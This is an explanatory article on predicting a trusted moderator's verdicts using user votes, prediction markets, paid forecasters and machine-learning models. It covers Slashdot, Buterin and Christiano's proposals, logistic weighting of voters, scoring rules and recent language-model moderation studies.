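# Predicting a trusted moderator's decisions from votes, markets and forecasters

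## What does it mean to predict a trusted moderator, and why do it?

Predicting a trusted moderator's decisions lets an organisation apply a small amount of careful human judgment to a large number of items. A forum, grant programme or scientific journal names a trusted moderator, a person or panel whose considered decision on an item, called a verdict, it will treat as correct. The moderator has time to judge only a small share of the items. For the rest, the organisation collects information that is easier to get, such as users' votes, bets or forecasts, uses it to estimate what the moderator would have decided, and acts on the estimate. It uses the few real verdicts to measure how accurate the estimates are and to improve them.

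The idea developed around online discussion, where careful judgment is plainly in short supply. The technology news site Slashdot faced this shortage in the late 1990s. Its founder, Rob Malda, writing as CmdrTaco (1999), recalled in *Slashdot Moderation* that the staff at first deleted annoying comments themselves, then picked about 25 helpers, then 400 more, and finally gave most regular readers an occasional turn as moderator. By then thousands of comments were arriving every day.

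Readers can vote on more comments than a trusted moderator could review, but their votes come slowly. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from 2003. A typical story received half of its comments within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of +4, on a scale from −1 to +5, took longer than that to reach it. Much of the conversation was therefore over before readers could use the score. Moderators rated 59% of the earliest fifth of comments but only 7% of the last fifth.

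Buterin (2015), in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About*, observed that unwanted comments stayed on Reddit's front page for an hour or two before downvotes sank them. Letting votes act faster wouldn't fix this because, he argued, any vocal minority could then censor comments with a quick burst of downvotes. Votes are also easy to fake, since one person can vote from several secretly controlled accounts (sockpuppets). Even honest votes mostly measure popularity rather than quality.

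### The basic loop

Take a forum that receives 10,000 comments a month, with a moderator who needs two minutes to judge one properly. Judging all of them would take about 333 hours, or two full-time jobs. Judging 1% of them takes a little over three hours. The forum could then work like this:

1. Signals arrive. Readers vote on a comment, report it, or bet on what will happen to it.
2. A predictor, which might be a trained model, a market price or an average of forecasts, turns those signals into an estimated verdict, such as an 85% chance that the moderator would hide the comment.
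3. The forum acts on the estimate straight away and hides the comment, leaves it up or promotes it.
4. The moderator judges 100 of the 10,000 comments. Each of these real verdicts is a spot check.
5. The spot checks correct the predictor. A model learns from its errors, and people who bet or forecast well gain money or influence over those who did badly.

Suppose the forum draws the 100 comments at random and the moderator agrees with its decisions on 92 of them. The best guess is then that the forum also mishandled 8% of the other 9,900, or about 800 comments. With a sample of only 100, though, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The moderator corrects the eight mistakes in the sample, but the others remain. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternatives, which are raw votes with an error rate nobody has measured, or another 330 hours of work.

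The moderator influences far more than the 100 comments because nobody knows in advance which ones the forum will pick, so people who bet on verdicts have a reason to be accurate about all of them. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked out one of the main versions of the scheme, noted that it fails if the moderator is the only source of information about what deserves to be seen. Somebody or something else has to be able to tell good comments from bad ones, at least roughly.

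### Where the idea came from

Slashdot had part of the loop by the early 2000s. Its moderators rated comments, and other logged-in users could then "rate the rating" of randomly selected posts, as the help page *Moderation and Metamoderation* puts it. These meta-moderators saw the comment and the moderator's label, such as "Troll" or "Insightful", and marked the rating fair or unfair. Moderators whose ratings were often marked unfair risked losing their place in the pool.

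Lampe and Resnick found that Slashdot's meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the ratings they checked, and with 77% of the negative ones. The 92% is probably inflated, because meta-moderators saw the original rating before they judged it. Even when at least two thirds of them called a negative rating unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. Slashdot also used a lot of checking, with more than five meta-moderations for every moderation. Its contribution was random checks of ratings, with consequences for the moderators who made them. It had no designated moderator whose verdict everyone else tried to predict.

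Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, took that step in November 2015, crediting Vlad Zamfir with many of the ideas. In Buterin's sketch, upvotes and downvotes on a comment are bets on whether a panel would call it good, and the comment's author must place the first bet, in its favour. In 99% of cases the panel never looks at the comment, and the market price only determines how prominently the site shows it. In the other 1% the panel votes, and the bettors win or lose depending on how well they predicted the result.

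A year later, in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2 December 2016), Christiano proposed a version without bets, which he called virtual moderation. A machine-learning model learns to predict the trusted moderator's decisions from users' votes, and the site acts on the predictions.

Six days later, Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, noted that the two schemes were similar and suggested combining them. Users would vote to express their own opinions and could separately bet on the moderator's decision. A model would set the opening odds, so people would need to bet only where they thought the model was wrong. The moderator would review the comments with the strongest disagreement. Christiano replied that the model needs no special role because an algorithm can trade in the market like anyone else, which would make virtual moderation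 a special case of Buterin's market.

One commenter on Dai's post objected that trading takes capital, which an algorithm has only if somebody supplies it, and that a forum that demands deposits will end up with very few contributors. Another thought a market would complicate the site for no good reason. Christiano replied that most users would never see the market and would go on voting, while a few gamblers and programs turned those votes into bets. That seems right, but the objection about deposits is harder to dismiss, and it applies particularly to Buterin's compulsory first bet.

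In 2018 Ozzie Gooen extended the idea beyond forums and called it "prediction-augmented evaluation". His example is a reviewer, Samantha, whose scores for research papers many people trust. Forecasters predict her score for each of 100 papers, and she then scores ten chosen at random. Gooen pointed out that reviewers could use the time saved to reach better verdicts. A reviewer who now spends four hours on every paper might spend 40 on each one selected.

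Coppola (2020) independently proposed the same scheme in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale*. He suggested training a model to predict an editorial team's ratings from users' ratings, and removing a message only if the editors marked it as toxic or very probably would have. The version he built was much cruder and used the number of flags to decide what the editors should look at first. *Venire* (2024), a system for Reddit communities, uses predictions differently. It trains a model on moderation logs to estimate how each moderator would rule, and sends the cases where they would probably disagree to a panel.

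Buterin returned to the subject in November 2024 with a more general claim. *From prediction markets to info finance* starts with any judgment process that a community trusts but finds slow and expensive. A market predicts what the process would conclude, and the community runs the real process perhaps 0.01% of the time. Buterin called this distilled human judgement, by analogy with training a small AI model to imitate a large one, and credited the economist Robin Hanson with the proposal. In 2025 he gave AI models a larger role, with models competing to make the predictions and a human jury deciding which of them did well.

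### Four kinds of predictor

In the discussion of his 2016 essay, Christiano listed four ways to produce the predictions: machine learning, prediction markets, contractors who earn more when they predict well, and voting with informal norms about what a vote means. In these prediction markets, people trade claims that pay out according to the moderator's verdict. The voting norms can be very simple. CmdrTaco told Slashdot's moderators to be impartial and not to mark a comment down just because they disagreed with it.

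| Predictor | Cost | Speed | Who loses if the prediction is wrong | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | Work to set up, then very little per item | Seconds, once there are signals to read | The site and its readers | Past verdicts to learn from, and informative signals |
| Prediction market | Usually a subsidy for each item | Minutes, if traders are watching | Traders, who lose their stakes | Traders with capital, and a real chance of a verdict |
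| Paid contractors | A fee for each forecast | Minutes to hours, depending on staffing | Contractors, through lower pay | A fair scoring rule, and enough spot checks to score each person |
| Voting with norms | Almost nothing | Often an hour or more | The site and its readers | Users who share the norm, and some way to exclude those who ignore it |

The market's weak point is that few people will study a single comment for the chance to win a few cents. Buterin accepted that markets with little trade often work badly, and that many people doubt they can work at all without subsidies. He expected AI traders to change this, so that a market with $10 of trade could give fairly good information. Gooen was less enthusiastic about markets, even with subsidies, because an evaluation system might need thousands of separate questions and he thought it would be less trouble for people to just state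 a probability.

The model used to be unable to make a prediction until users had voted, which was a weakness. In 2016 Christiano thought machine learning was nowhere near good enough to judge comments from their text, and he assumed that users' behaviour would be the main signal. A current language model can read a comment and produce a first estimate before any user has reacted to it, though it still needs the moderator's verdicts to learn where this moderator differs from others.

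The four are also easy to combine. A model can trade in a market, a contractor can consult a model, and votes can inform all three.

### Opinions and predictions

A comment can make a point many readers agree with and also insult somebody. A reader might honestly answer yes to "Do you like this?" and no to "Would the moderator keep this?" A spot check can confirm or refute only the second answer, which is why a site can pay people for getting it right.

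Market traders and contractors have to predict what the moderator would decide, and Slashdot's norms pushed voters some way towards doing the same. A model is more flexible because it can predict the moderator's decision from users' own opinions. If one user reliably upvotes what the moderator hides, that user's upvote counts as evidence against a comment. Users can therefore keep giving their own opinions, which is probably the biggest practical attraction of Christiano's version.

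Buterin doubted that predictions should replace opinions everywhere. In a later write-up of his market design, he recommended it for posts that are unambiguously spam, scams or otherwise malicious. In more subjective cases, he wrote, it really matters that community members give their own opinion when they vote, whereas they only guess at someone else's when they bet.

This point is more about what a site's operators want to know than about how accurately anyone can predict it. Hardly anyone disagrees about a phishing link, so the operators lose nothing by asking members only for the moderator's likely view. If they ask only for predictions about a satirical poem or a political essay, they never learn what members value, and they apply one person's taste to everything members read. Dai's combined design avoids some of this by keeping the votes separate from the bets.

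In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano wrote that he hoped similar systems would go well beyond spam and one day structure policy discussions that shape what major powers do. A commenter answered that when the stakes are that high, choosing the moderator becomes much harder, and that prediction markets don't help with the choice. That objection looks correct, because the loop can reproduce a moderator's judgment with little effort but gives no reason to trust it.

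### Probabilities and calibration

Most predictors produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Models and forecasters give the probability directly, while a market's price implies it. INFORMS (2011), the professional society for operations research, gives the usual interpretation of that price. If a claim pays $100 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, its price is a reasonable estimate of the probability that traders as a group assign to the event. A claim on "the moderator would hide this" that trades at $80 therefore implies a chance of about 80%.

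A probability lets the site weigh its two possible mistakes against each other. Let $p$ be the chance that the moderator would hide a comment, $H$ the harm of hiding a good comment and $S$ the harm of showing a bad one. Hiding the comment has an expected harm of $(1-p)H$, and showing it has an expected harm of $pS$. Hiding is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+S}.$$

If a site considers hiding a good comment four times as bad as showing a bad one, it should hide comments only when $p$ is above 80%.

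This works only if the predictor is what forecasters call calibrated, meaning that the moderator would hide about 80% of the comments to which it gives an 80% chance of being hidden, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can be slow to check. If 200 comments get an 80% chance in a month, a forum that checks one comment in a hundred will see only about two verdicts on them. It has to pool many months of verdicts, or group comments with similar probabilities, before it can tell whether the predictor is calibrated.

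A predictor has to be more than calibrated to be useful. If the moderator would hide 5% of all comments, a forecaster who answers "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which ones to hide. A good predictor also has to separate the comments, giving most of them probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and still be right as often as those probabilities imply.

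## How does a model learn the moderator's verdict from users' votes?

Virtual moderation, as Christiano proposed it in 2016, is a standard case of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Each spot check provides one example, with the users' votes on a comment as the inputs and the moderator's verdict as the answer, or label. With enough examples, the program can estimate how strongly each user's vote is evidence for or against a given verdict.

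The simplest suitable model is logistic regression. Let $x_i$ be +1 if user $i$ upvoted a comment, −1 if they downvoted it and 0 if they didn't vote, and let $p$ be the probability that the moderator would promote the comment. The model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of promotion, which is zero when $p$ is 50%. The intercept $b$ is the log-odds for a comment with no votes, and $w_i$ is the weight on user $i$'s vote. The weight is negative for a user who tends to upvote comments the moderator rejects.

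Suppose the intercept is −0.4 and three users, Ana, Ben and Cara, have weights of 1.5, 0.2 and −0.8. Ana and Ben upvote a comment and Cara downvotes it. The log-odds are

$$-0.4 + 1.5(1) + 0.2(1) + (-0.8)(-1) = 2.1,$$

which gives a probability of about 0.89. Cara's downvote raises the estimate because she usually dislikes what the moderator likes. If users make their mistakes independently, and are as accurate on good comments as on bad ones, the weights correspond to matching the moderator 82% of the time for Ana, 55% for Ben and 31% for Cara.

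A site that only counted votes would give this comment a score of +1. It would give the same score to any other comment with two upvotes and one downvote, although the model's estimates for such comments differ enormously:

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Vote count | Log-odds | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | +1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| Up | Down | Up | +1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Down | Up | Up | +1 | −2.5 | 8% |

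The program finds the weights by reducing its error on past verdicts. One common method updates them after every spot check. Let $y$ be 1 if the moderator promotes the comment and 0 otherwise. Each weight then changes by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y-p)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the moderator declines to promote the comment that the model put at 89%, and $\eta$ is 0.1, Ana's weight falls from 1.5 to 1.41 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.11. Cara voted against the comment and turned out to be right, so her weight rises from −0.8 to −0.71. One verdict changes little, but a long run of them can turn a negative weight positive.

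Fitting all the weights together also limits the influence of users who copy each other. If Ana has a friend who always votes as she does, a simple vote count doubles her influence. The model instead gives the two accounts together roughly the weight Ana would get alone, because the second vote adds no information. This makes the simplest sockpuppet attacks less effective, though an attacker can also plant misleading patterns of votes for the model to learn.

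### Users with few votes and comments with few voters

A new user who has voted on three spot-checked comments and matched the moderator each time has a perfect record, which taken at face value would justify an unlimited weight. The usual remedy is to start every user's estimated accuracy near the average and adjust it as evidence comes in. A forum could treat each newcomer as if they arrived with ten earlier checks, six of them correct. Three more matches would bring the newcomer's estimated accuracy to 9 in 13, or 69%, and their weight to 0.8. A regular with 90 matches in 100 would reach 87% and a weight of 1.9. In logistic regression, a penalty on weights far from the average has much the same effect.

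*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) used a shared starting estimate of this kind to decide which news stories a social network should send to a fact-checker. The logistic model above ignores users who don't vote, but a network often knows who saw a story and chose not to flag it, and the paper's model uses that information too. It gives each user one accuracy for fake stories, another for real ones, and a probability of not reviewing the story at all.

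A user who reviews a fifth of the stories they see and judges 90% of those correctly will flag 18% of fake stories and 2% of real ones, so a flag from them multiplies the odds that a story is fake by nine. If they don't flag the story, the odds are multiplied by 0.82/0.98, or about 0.84. That is weak evidence from one user, but if ten such users don't flag the story, the odds fall by a factor of six, which cancels most of the effect of a single flag.

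Comments with few voters are harder to predict because there are fewer votes to add up. If only Ben has voted for a comment, its estimated chance of promotion is 45%, compared with 40% for a comment with no votes. That estimate is reasonable, but it is too close to 40% to be much use to the forum. The forum can wait for more votes, or add inputs that don't depend on this comment's voters, such as the author's record or a language model's score for the text. Christiano also suggested using upvotes from people with high karma (a site's running total of the votes a user has received) as an input, which lets the model learn about these voters as a group when it has little data on any one of them.

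Most comments have votes but no verdict, and a program can learn from them which users vote alike. A verdict on a comment that Ana voted on then also gives some information about users who vote like her. Methods that combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones are called semi-supervised. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano thought the problem was tractable but saw it as a technical risk that would deter most sites.

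One commenter objected that LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, had far less data than Reddit, and that one person could read and rate every comment there. The objection seems right for a forum of that size. A separate weight for every user makes sense only where many users have each voted on a fair number of spot-checked comments. A small forum would probably do better with a handful of weights for groups of users.

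### Estimating reliability without a moderator

It is possible to estimate how reliable voters are without any verdicts. The best-known method is Dawid–Skene aggregation, named after the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979. Applied to comments, it works like this:

1. Guess whether each comment is good from the majority of its votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each user upvotes good comments and how often they upvote bad ones.
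3. Guess again whether each comment is good, this time giving more influence to the users who look reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

Dawid–Skene works well when most people are trying to answer the same factual question and some are careless. It can fail badly when the majority wants something different from the moderator. Suppose 70 of 100 users upvote jokes, the other 30 downvote them, and the moderator hides jokes. Dawid–Skene will label jokes as good and rate the 30 users who agree with the moderator as unreliable. More votes won't correct this, because every new joke repeats the pattern. A supervised model can learn that the 30 are better guides if it has enough of the moderator's verdicts on jokes.

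If every "good" in a Dawid–Skene solution becomes "bad", and every user's accuracy flips to match, the solution fits the votes exactly as well as before. With votes alone, the only way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that most users are better than chance. A trusted moderator's verdicts show directly which one is right. Tschiatschek and colleagues' method uses the same two accuracies per user as Dawid–Skene, but learns them from stories an expert has checked.

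### The regret argument

Christiano's main reason for thinking that a learned model could cope with hostile voters was a result from the theory of online learning. The theory compares a program that learns as it goes with the best fixed set of weights anyone could have chosen in hindsight. The difference in their total error is called regret. If $\ell_t(w)$ is the error that weights $w$ produce on the $t$-th verdict, and $w_t$ are the weights the program had at that moment, the regret after $T$ verdicts is

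$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t) - \min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w).$$

For logistic regression with weights of limited size, standard algorithms keep $R_T$ below $c\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $c$. The average regret per verdict is then at most $c/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

One of the weightings in the comparison gives every hostile user a weight of zero and every honest user the best available weight. The learning program must do nearly as well as this weighting, even without information about who is hostile. It may do better, because a user who reliably votes the wrong way is informative and gets a negative weight.

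The strength of this guarantee depends on $c$, which grows with the number of users and the size of their weights. If $c$ were 5, the bound would allow an average excess error of 0.5 after 100 verdicts and 0.05 after 10,000. On the usual logarithmic scale, a model that always answers 50% has an error of 0.69, so the guarantee after 100 verdicts is almost useless. Models usually do much better than such bounds, but a forum with thousands of accounts and a few hundred verdicts can't rely on the theorem.

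The argument also takes the comments as given. Christiano accepted that attackers who can post as well as vote can make the prediction problem harder, and said his essay had made no claim about security. The bound covers only total error over the whole period, so an account could still build up a good record and then abuse it.

Tschiatschek and colleagues proved a related result about a program that also chooses which stories the expert checks. Suppose one user is known to be slightly better than chance, while another is either always right or always wrong. A program that acts only on its best estimate of each user's accuracy may follow the first user forever and never request the checks that would reveal which kind the second is. Its regret then grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm, Detective, instead draws a plausible accuracy for each user at random and acts as if it were true,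 so it sometimes follows the second user and learns about them. In a simplified setting, its regret grows roughly with the square root of time, although the constant in the bound may be exponential in the number of users.

The test of Detective used a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people, but simulated the news and everyone's behaviour. Each round brought 25 stories, about a fifth of them fake, and an expert could check five. Detective spared nearly as many people from fake news as a program that knew which stories were fake. It stayed effective when most users were spammers, while a program that trusted everyone equally got worse as the share of spammers rose.

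The experiment with simulated spammers supports learning a weight for each user over treating all users alike, but it is weak evidence about determined attackers. The spammers gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, so once a program detects this pattern, their votes are as useful as those of users who are right 90% of the time. Real manipulators would presumably vote honestly on most things and lie about the few they care about.

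### Early systems trained on real verdicts

By 2018, the games company Valve had built a large system that predicted human verdicts. Players of its shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* could report suspected cheats, and other players acted as jurors, watching replays and deciding whether to convict. Valve's model, VACnet, estimated the chance that jurors would convict. Its input was a sequence of 140 shots from one player, with the weapon, distance and result of each shot and the movement of the player's aim just before and after it.

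The jurors convicted 80–95% of the players VACnet referred to them, but only 15–30% of those referred by other players, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. These figures don't measure how many cheats VACnet missed. John McDonald, the Valve programmer who presented the system, said that subtle cheats remained difficult.

Valve kept the jurors and the player reports, which gave VACnet a supply of fresh verdicts. When jurors learned to recognise a new cheat, Valve retrained the model on their decisions, and the conviction rate could approach 100% for a short time until the cheats adapted. In the summary of his talk, McDonald (2018) said that picking up new cheating behaviour took hours and that some types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. A forum that stopped collecting verdicts once its model worked well would lose this ability to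 keep up with new behaviour.

On Reddit the models mostly learned from text. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, trained a separate classifier for each of 100 subreddits (Reddit's communities). Each classifier learned from the comments that the subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number that they had left up.

*Venire*, the 2024 system that sends contested cases to a panel, also used the moderator's identity to predict decisions. The researchers put a marker for a particular moderator at the start of each comment and trained a language model to predict that moderator's decision. The model could therefore learn that one moderator is stricter than another, much as a vote-based model learns that Ana's upvote means more than Ben's.

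They tried it on three sets of judgments:

- On about 108,000 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, the model predicted individual ratings with 82% accuracy. Answering "not toxic" every time would have scored about 71%.
- On a more realistic task, 34 paid crowdworkers applied the rule against rudeness from the debating subreddit r/ChangeMyView. With 3,280 training comments, the model matched individual judgments 73% of the time and the majority view 77% of the time.
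- Trained on 3,369 decisions from r/ChangeMyView's real moderation log, it reached 75%.

The last figure may overstate how well the model performs. Reddit moderators choose which cases to take, so a log records each moderator's decisions only on the cases they picked. A model can predict those decisions well and still be wrong about how the same moderator would rule on the rest. Choosing cases for spot checks at random avoids this problem.

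*Venire* was more useful for deciding where to add human effort. Sending just over 30% of cases to a panel gave about the same consistency as sending all of them on the toxicity data, and about 60% was needed on the crowdworkers' data. The best rule was to convene a panel when the first person's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Picking the cases with the most predicted disagreement didn't improve consistency, because on an evenly split case a few extra people are about as likely to side with the minority as with the majority.

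### Language models that predict moderators

A new community can't use a model that needs thousands of its own past decisions. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this by combining models from established communities. They trained seven small language models, each on about 8,000 comments from a different subreddit, to predict whether the moderators had removed a comment. For a comment from an unfamiliar community, the system finds which of the seven subreddits the comment most resembles and combines the predictions of their models, for example by majority vote. A second version has five models that each specialise in one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam.

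Both versions were tested on 30 subreddits left out of the models' training data. Their F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the system flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| System | Micro-F1 on 30 unseen subreddits |
|---|---|
| Seven community models, best version | 0.72 |
| Five violation models, best version | 0.67 |
| One small model trained on all seven subreddits | 0.66 |
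| GPT-4o-mini, untrained for the task | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 0.52 |
| Detoxify, a general toxicity detector | 0.38 |

Verdicts from other communities clearly help, and a generic idea of toxicity is a poor substitute for what moderators do. But scores vary more across communities than the averages suggest. In one set of tests, which covered two ways of matching comments to models, the community version scored from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, while the violation version stayed between 0.58 and 0.69. A new forum couldn't know its score in advance, so it would still need its own spot checks. The removals also date from 2016 and 2017, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

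*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, which makes the task difficult and the scores imprecise. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others.

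The researchers compared giving a model Bluesky's written policy with showing it past decisions. The best results were almost identical, at 0.60 and 0.59, though using past decisions cost about three times as much with the commercial models. Examples of a moderator's verdicts might therefore be a useful substitute when nobody has written down the moderator's standards. But this evidence is only indirect, because the researchers themselves supplied the correct answers. The test shows that models can apply a policy roughly as these researchers would, which is easier than predicting what a particular moderator will do.

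Predicting real moderators' decisions from text is much harder. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits and gave six language models a comment, the subreddit's description and its rules. Half the test cases had ended in removal and half in approval, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had contradicted each other.

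Some of this failure is due to missing information rather than the models' ability. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on a whole conversation, which a comment's own text wouldn't reveal. All the decisions also predate December 2022, and the six models weren't the strongest available. A better model would probably improve on 0.61, but it would still lack the information missing from its input.

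The logs also contain many decisions that no trusted moderator made. Bots took 44% of the actions, and when a dispute began with a bot and ended with a human, the human was usually restoring something the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics looked for "tren". A model trained on every removal in such a log will partly learn to imitate the filters. Training only on human decisions, or on the final action after any appeal, would be safer.

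Even a model trained on human removals can learn the wrong lesson. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes a test of subreddit classifiers on 50 artificial comments that contained the word "mod" but didn't criticise moderators. For 34% of subreddits, the classifiers marked more than 80% of these comments for removal. Some communities may dislike any talk of moderation. But moderators often remove complaints about themselves, so it is also quite possible that the classifiers learned to flag the word "mod" rather than the complaints. A few spot checks on comments like these would show which explanation is right.

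On some questions, moderators may agree so little that there is hardly a shared verdict to predict. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced moderators which of 225 comments needed intervention of any kind, including help with staying on topic or making a clearer argument. Their agreement was 0.055, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions based on measures of the comments' quality had almost no correlation with any of the experts' answers. A model could still learn one moderator's habits, but those would reflect a personal style more than a shared standard.

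### Do votes still add anything to text?

Christiano's original reason for relying on votes was that software couldn't judge a comment's text. Language models have weakened that reason. Neither *MoMoE* nor the 2026 Bluesky and Reddit tests included votes in their models' input, so it is still an open question whether votes improve a prediction that already uses the text.

The older evidence is mixed. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015), a study of comments on news sites, found that moderators were likely to delete posts that users had reported, though this may be partly because reports draw moderators' attention to posts. It also found that only 4% of votes on Breitbart were downvotes, which leaves a model with few negative signals. Valve's experience suggests that direct evidence of what somebody did can be far more useful than complaints about it.

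Votes seem most likely to help where the text is ambiguous and readers have information the model lacks. Alipour and colleagues found that trolling and brigading, in which users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it, were more common in disputed cases than in undisputed ones. A single comment from a brigade may look innocent even when the sudden arrival of dozens of unfamiliar voters looks suspicious. A good language model can probably identify spam or an obvious slur without votes.

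A forum could settle the question for itself by adapting a measure that Alipour and colleagues used to find out how much a comment's text reveals about the verdict. It would train one model on text alone and another on text and votes, and compare the probabilities they gave to the verdict $y$ that the moderator actually reached:

$$\text{gain from votes} = \log_2 p(y \mid \text{text, votes}) - \log_2 p(y \mid \text{text}).$$

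If the first probability is 75% and the second 60%, the votes added 0.32 bits of information about that comment. The average over a random sample of spot checks would show whether votes are worth collecting for this purpose. The moderator would have to judge without seeing the score, or the votes might influence the verdict they are supposed to predict. The models should also use only the votes that arrived before the forum had to act.

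## How can people be paid to predict a verdict that is rarely given?

A site that pays people to forecast the moderator's verdicts can measure their accuracy only on the few items the moderator judges. Honest forecasting is still the forecasters' best strategy, as long as the site picks those items at random.

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $r$ that the moderator would hide a comment. If the moderator then judges the comment, let $y$ be 1 if they hide it and 0 if they keep it. Under the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier rule, the site pays the forecaster, in dollars,

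$$1-(y-r)^2.$$

A forecaster who really believes that the probability is $p$ expects to earn

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=p$. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects 84 cents from reporting 0.8, 83 cents from reporting 0.9, 80 cents from reporting 1 and 75 cents from reporting 0.5. A payment formula is called a proper scoring rule if an honest report has the highest expected payment.

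Now suppose the moderator judges the comment only with probability $q$, and the site pays nothing otherwise. If the choice of comment is unrelated to its verdict, the forecaster expects

$$q\,[\,1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2\,].$$

Multiplying by $q$ reduces the expected payment but doesn't change which report maximizes it, so reporting 0.8 is still best whether the moderator judges every comment or one in a million.

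The reward for honesty shrinks too. At a 1% checking rate, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 gains only 0.04 cents by saying so instead of claiming certainty. To restore the original incentive, the site has to pay 100 times as much on each checked comment. The moderator still saves time, but the forecaster's expected income and the site's total bill are then the same as if the moderator judged everything.

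They also make income erratic. Someone who makes 1,000 forecasts a month, always with 80% confidence, and is paid 10 cents times the score on each would earn about $84 if every forecast were checked, with a standard deviation of 76 cents. If each forecast had a 1% chance of being checked and paid $10 times the score when it was, the average would still be $84, but the standard deviation would be $27.50. Someone who makes only 100 forecasts at that rate of checking has a 37% chance of earning nothing.

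Most of this variation comes from luck in how many checks occur. The site could remove that luck by paying a flat 8.4 cents per forecast and, on each check, adding or subtracting $10 times the difference between the actual score and 0.84. The standard deviation falls to about $7.60, and honest forecasts still earn the most on average. But a forecaster who puts 80% on the wrong verdict owes $4.80 when it is checked, so the site needs to hold deposits or back pay to cover such losses. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh enough penalties can motivate people even when checks are rare, but that most real applications can't charge people for bad work. Prizes for the top forecasters avoid negative payments, but they can tempt people to exaggerate, since a more variable score has a better chance of coming first.

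Forecasters can also be honest without reading the comment. If the moderator hides half of all reported comments, someone who hasn't read one can honestly say 50% and expect a score of 0.75. Suppose reading it would let them say either 80% or 20%, raising their expected score to 0.84. If reading takes two cents' worth of their time and the site pays $M$ dollars times the score for each comment it checks, reading is worthwhile only when $0.09\,qM$ is at least 0.02, where $q$ is the checking rate. At a 1% checking rate, $M$ has to be about $22. The site can get the same effort by checking more often and paying less each time.

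### When some items are likelier to get a check

A moderator with time for 100 comments would probably rather spend it on disputed ones than on obvious spam. This can break the result. Let $q_1$ be the chance of a check on a comment the moderator would hide, and $q_0$ the chance on one they would keep. The forecaster's best report is now

$$r^*=\frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0},$$

which is the probability that the moderator hides the comment given that a check occurs. Suppose the site checks comments that attract complaints, and this makes a bad comment five times as likely to get a check as a good one. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that the moderator would hide a comment will report 56%. If the site hides everything above 50%, it will hide a comment that its own forecaster thinks is probably fine. Checking highly rated research papers more often inflates forecasts of their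 scores in the same way.

The distortion comes only from information the forecaster doesn't have yet. If all the complaints arrive before the forecasts, forecasters take them into account and the extra checks don't distort the forecasts. If complaints can arrive later, the site can correct for them by dividing each payment by the chance of a check, which it sets. A forecast on a comment with a 5% chance of a check then pays 20 times the basic rate if the comment is checked, and one on a comment with a 1% chance pays 100 times. Every forecast has the same expected payment as it would if every comment were checked.

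The problem is more serious when the forecasts determine which item gets checked. Researchers have studied it in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In these markets, people forecast the result of each option, the organiser picks the option forecast to do best, and bets on the others are void.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this rewards lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, voids the solar market and pays her nothing for her correction. If she gives solar 1/3 but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse investment, and she can expect a payment of 2/9,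 under a version of the quadratic rule, for correcting the solar forecast.

A journal that always sent the paper with the highest forecast to its trusted reviewer would create the same temptation. Someone with special knowledge of the second-ranked paper could profit by pushing the first paper's forecast below the second's.

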